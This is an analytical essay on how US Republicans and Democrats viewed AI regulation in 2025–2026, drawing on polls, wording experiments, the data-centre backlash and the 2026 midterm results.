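In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in Pew's earlier surveys, going back to 2021.

Democrats have since become the more negative party. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans, but only 35% of Democrats, had grown more positive about AI over the past year. By October, 47% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats thought AI was bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In the same poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, but majorities of both parties saw a high risk that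 AI would hack secure computer systems. Republicans who think the extinction risk is overblown can still have a reason to support frontier safety laws, because those laws also address hacking.

The most useful survey on regulation is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it put the same question to mostly the same people twice. Each time, about 1,300 adults said whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI.

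| Republicans' answers | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 53% | 58% |
| About the right amount | 38% | 31% |
| Too much | 7% | 9% |

Among Democrats, the share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80%. The margin of error for the 515 Republicans in the summer survey is about 5.6 points, so their five-point rise could be due to chance. The federal government had regulated AI very little by then, so the 31% who thought the amount was about right were closer to Trump's position than their answer suggests. Even combined with the 9% who wanted less regulation, they were a minority of the party.

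Two October polls, both taken after Trump's "hoax" posts, found that most Republicans wanted more or stricter AI regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive pollster, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters also found 61% of Republicans in favour of stricter rules, along with 80% of Democrats, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

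Most evidence of what voters think about safety testing comes from campaigners. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats would support a formal government review of powerful models before wide release, the Star-Telegram reported. Such groups choose questions that suit their cause, but the result is close to what independent pollsters found about regulation in general. A Politico poll in May found that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted AI to develop without federal safeguards. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has since proposed government-supervised audits, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

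### How wording changes the answers

Other surveys asked people to weigh safety or the public interest against speed or innovation. In spring 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether protecting the public interest should come before innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), which does not name its sponsor, asked 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September whether they put safety or innovation first.

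| Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 58% | 80% |
| There should be more regulation (Navigator Research) | 61% | 74% |
| Government should formally review powerful models (Star-Telegram) | 64% | 76% |
| Safety comes before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 73% | 80% |
| The public interest comes before innovation (Fox News) | 77% | 83% |
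| Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 79% | 88% |

The vaguer the question, the more Republicans agree and the smaller the gap between the parties, because hardly anyone wants to oppose the public interest. Gallup's word "maintain" also suggests that the rules already exist, and its question combines AI safety with data security, which people may want for different reasons. Advocates who cite the 79% as support for a particular bill are therefore overstating their case, and Annenberg's 58% is a safer figure to use.

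Mentioning China makes people less willing to slow AI development. In a Politico poll in September, most respondents thought AI might destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping America's lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. Republicans were again less supportive than Democrats.

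Politico asked about giving up the lead to slow down, whereas Change Research asked about giving it up for stricter rules, which need not slow anyone much. Neither question describes the choice in a typical bill. A 30-day test would shorten an average American lead of seven months by about a month at most, and voters might well accept that even if they would reject a year's pause.

Offering the free market as the alternative to regulation seems to make less difference. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a September survey of 1,074 likely voters in which 64% said government needed to regulate AI and 26% said it needed to stay out of the way and let the market decide.

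### Trust in companies, Washington and the states

Voters don't trust technology companies to ensure safety on their own. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans said these companies weren't doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). An earlier Fox News poll found that 63% of voters also lacked faith in Washington's ability to regulate AI properly. Many people must therefore want the government to regulate AI even though they expect it to do so badly.

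Voters who distrust Washington disagree about who should regulate AI instead, though a libertarian could fairly say that their distrust supports his view. In December 2025, Fox News found them split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and only about one in ten wanted no regulation. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. The outside auditors in the FRONTIER Act come closest to that, though Navigator didn't ask about the bill.

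More Republicans want the federal government than the states to take the lead on AI, but few would bar states from regulating it. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 which should lead, Republicans chose the federal government by 47% to 15%, and 37% weren't sure. In an AI Policy Institute poll in June, half of voters said they would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let states make their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them from regulating AI, according to *The AI Safety Majority*. Among Republicans, 20% would bar them.

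These results are compatible, because a voter can prefer one national rule and still object to cancelling Utah's law before that rule exists. The 2025 moratorium would have cancelled state laws like Utah's without setting a national rule to replace them.

### Change after Trump's September posts

If Republicans followed Trump, fewer of them should have worried about AI after 14 September, and at first sight that is what happened. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which the figures were 54% and 76%. The gap between the parties was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second.

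But different pollsters asked different samples slightly different questions, so differences in method may explain some of that change. Pollsters who repeated their own questions did not find Republicans turning against regulation. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation in Navigator's earlier survey and 61% did in October. The share of Democrats rose from 63% to 74%, which accounts for all of the growth in the party gap. Rasmussen's figure for all likely voters rose from 61% in March to 64% just after the posts.

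Trump may have made Republicans feel less urgency without persuading them that rules are unnecessary. The October polls can't show whether he did, because by then he had also sponsored the White House accord, and Republicans who wanted stricter rules could have thought they were agreeing with him.

Many Republicans hadn't noticed where Trump stood, or hadn't decided what they thought of it. In *Trump and AI*, whose polling began the day after the posts, 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure.

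### Experiments on political cues

People often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from a politician they trust. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of state legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy and attributes it partly to the lack of established partisan cues. Trump has now given Republicans such a cue. A proper test of its effect would show his posts to a random half of the Republicans surveyed before asking all of them about AI rules. The published experiments are close to this design but don't match it exactly.

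*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, or nothing. About 64% of those who read nothing wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.

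If Trump's posts had the same effect on Republicans as the optimistic statement, Annenberg's 58% would fall to about 55%, or to about 50% if the effect were three times as large. The politician in the experiment had no party, and the statements were mainly about jobs and the economy, so Trump's effect on Republicans' views of safety rules could be quite different.

On subjects other than AI, Trump is more persuasive than an anonymous speaker. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports that, in a randomized Politico experiment, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed. Endorsements from other Republican lawmakers had much smaller effects, less than half as large by some measures. If this carries over to AI, John Thune's support for a safety bill would win over far fewer Republican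 voters than Trump's signature.

The Institute for Family Studies, which wants tighter rules, tested five quotations on voters for its paper *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. In the results, 44% of voters agreed with Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man, and Marc Andreessen's statement did worst of the five. The institute chose the quotations, so Andreessen's result may reflect which of his statements it picked.

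Battiston and colleagues also found that almost 43% of their respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% went to the website and signed. Opinions that people rarely act on put little pressure on politicians, which helps explain how Congress could leave a popular demand unmet for three years.

### Republican candidates in 2026

Republicans running for office had more reason than the president to notice the polls. Four days after the president's posts, Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had said they took AI's risks seriously. Mike Rogers went further than most. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported that he asked for slower development and proposed a national security framework for AI.

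Rogers's break with Trump on AI did not stop his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, from using the president's statements on AI against him. El-Sayed told voters that Rogers would put "whatever Donald Trump wants over you". A Republican candidate who breaks with Trump on AI may therefore annoy the president without getting much credit from people who dislike the president.

Other candidates responded to things voters had already seen, such as a child's chatbot or an electricity bill, whereas testing for biological weapons risks is meant to prevent a harm that has not happened. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and on restricting chatbots' contact with minors, but took no position on the dangers of frontier models. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they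 use.

### The backlash against data centres

Opposition to data centres grew much faster in 2026 than support for regulation. Annenberg asked people whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area. Between its two surveys, the share of Republicans opposed rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of Democrats from 57% to 69%. The 15-point rise among Republicans is too large to be chance, unlike the change in support for regulation.

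Fewer Republicans opposed data centres when the question wasn't about their own neighbourhood. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of Republicans wanted to limit the building of data centres. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) put Republican opposition at 47% and contrasted it with Trump's claim that the backlash was a Democratic hoax. Trump had written in August that communities opposed to data centres, including many people who had voted for him, "want to be backwards and poor".

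Rogers endorsed a pause on new data centres in Michigan on 20 August (Cama, 2026, *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*), more than three weeks before he called for slower AI development. ABC News describes his proposal as a one-year moratorium. Data centres divide conservatives along unusual lines because a town that refuses one is exercising local control but also stopping a landowner from selling to a willing buyer.

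On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, with various restrictions, according to Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are weak evidence of support for frontier safety law. Opponents of the projects cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), and a safety law would change none of those. The measures also appeared mainly in places where a data centre was in dispute, so the voters weren't representative of the country.

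Annenberg's figures give a better reason for doubt. Republican opposition to local data centres rose by 15 points while the share of Republicans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country slipped from 38% to 36%, so growing pessimism about AI doesn't explain the increased opposition. The overlap between opposing data centres and wanting more AI regulation could also be small. If 54% of Republicans oppose local data centres and 58% think government has regulated AI too little, as few as 12% might hold both views. The true figure is probably much higher, but it can't be worked out from the local measures.

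### What the congressional results showed about AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was newly prominent in the campaign, and candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale. But AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and the ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

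That judgment fits the polls taken before the election, which gave neither party a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, a Rasmussen poll gave Democrats a significant one. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of Republicans thought their party would handle AI better, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

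The political committees' results are less decisive than they look. Transformer reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but in a wave election a committee's record depends heavily on how many candidates it backed from each party. Suppose Democrats win 80% of the contested races and Republicans 20%. A committee that backed 20 Democrats and 10 Republicans would expect 18 winners out of 30, and one that backed 10 Democrats and 20 Republicans would expect 12, even if no voter had thought about AI. Committees can also improve their record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A fairer test would compare each candidate with others of the same party in similar districts.

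Races like Michigan's are also hard to interpret because voters could not choose between regulating AI and leaving it alone. Rogers wanted to slow AI down, and El-Sayed attacked Trump's opposition to rules.

The results could still affect what politicians do. Leading the Future spent money to make candidates afraid to support strict rules, and its poor record weakens that threat, whatever the cause. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

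Republicans who kept their seats may feel less pressure than the national result suggests, because many represent safe districts where the main danger is a primary challenger endorsed by Trump. The Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy group, argues that supporting AI companies is risky in those districts too. Its report *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey in which Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate those companies and make them liable for harm. But the survey asked about hypothetical candidates, and in a real primary voters would also know which candidate Trump had endorsed.
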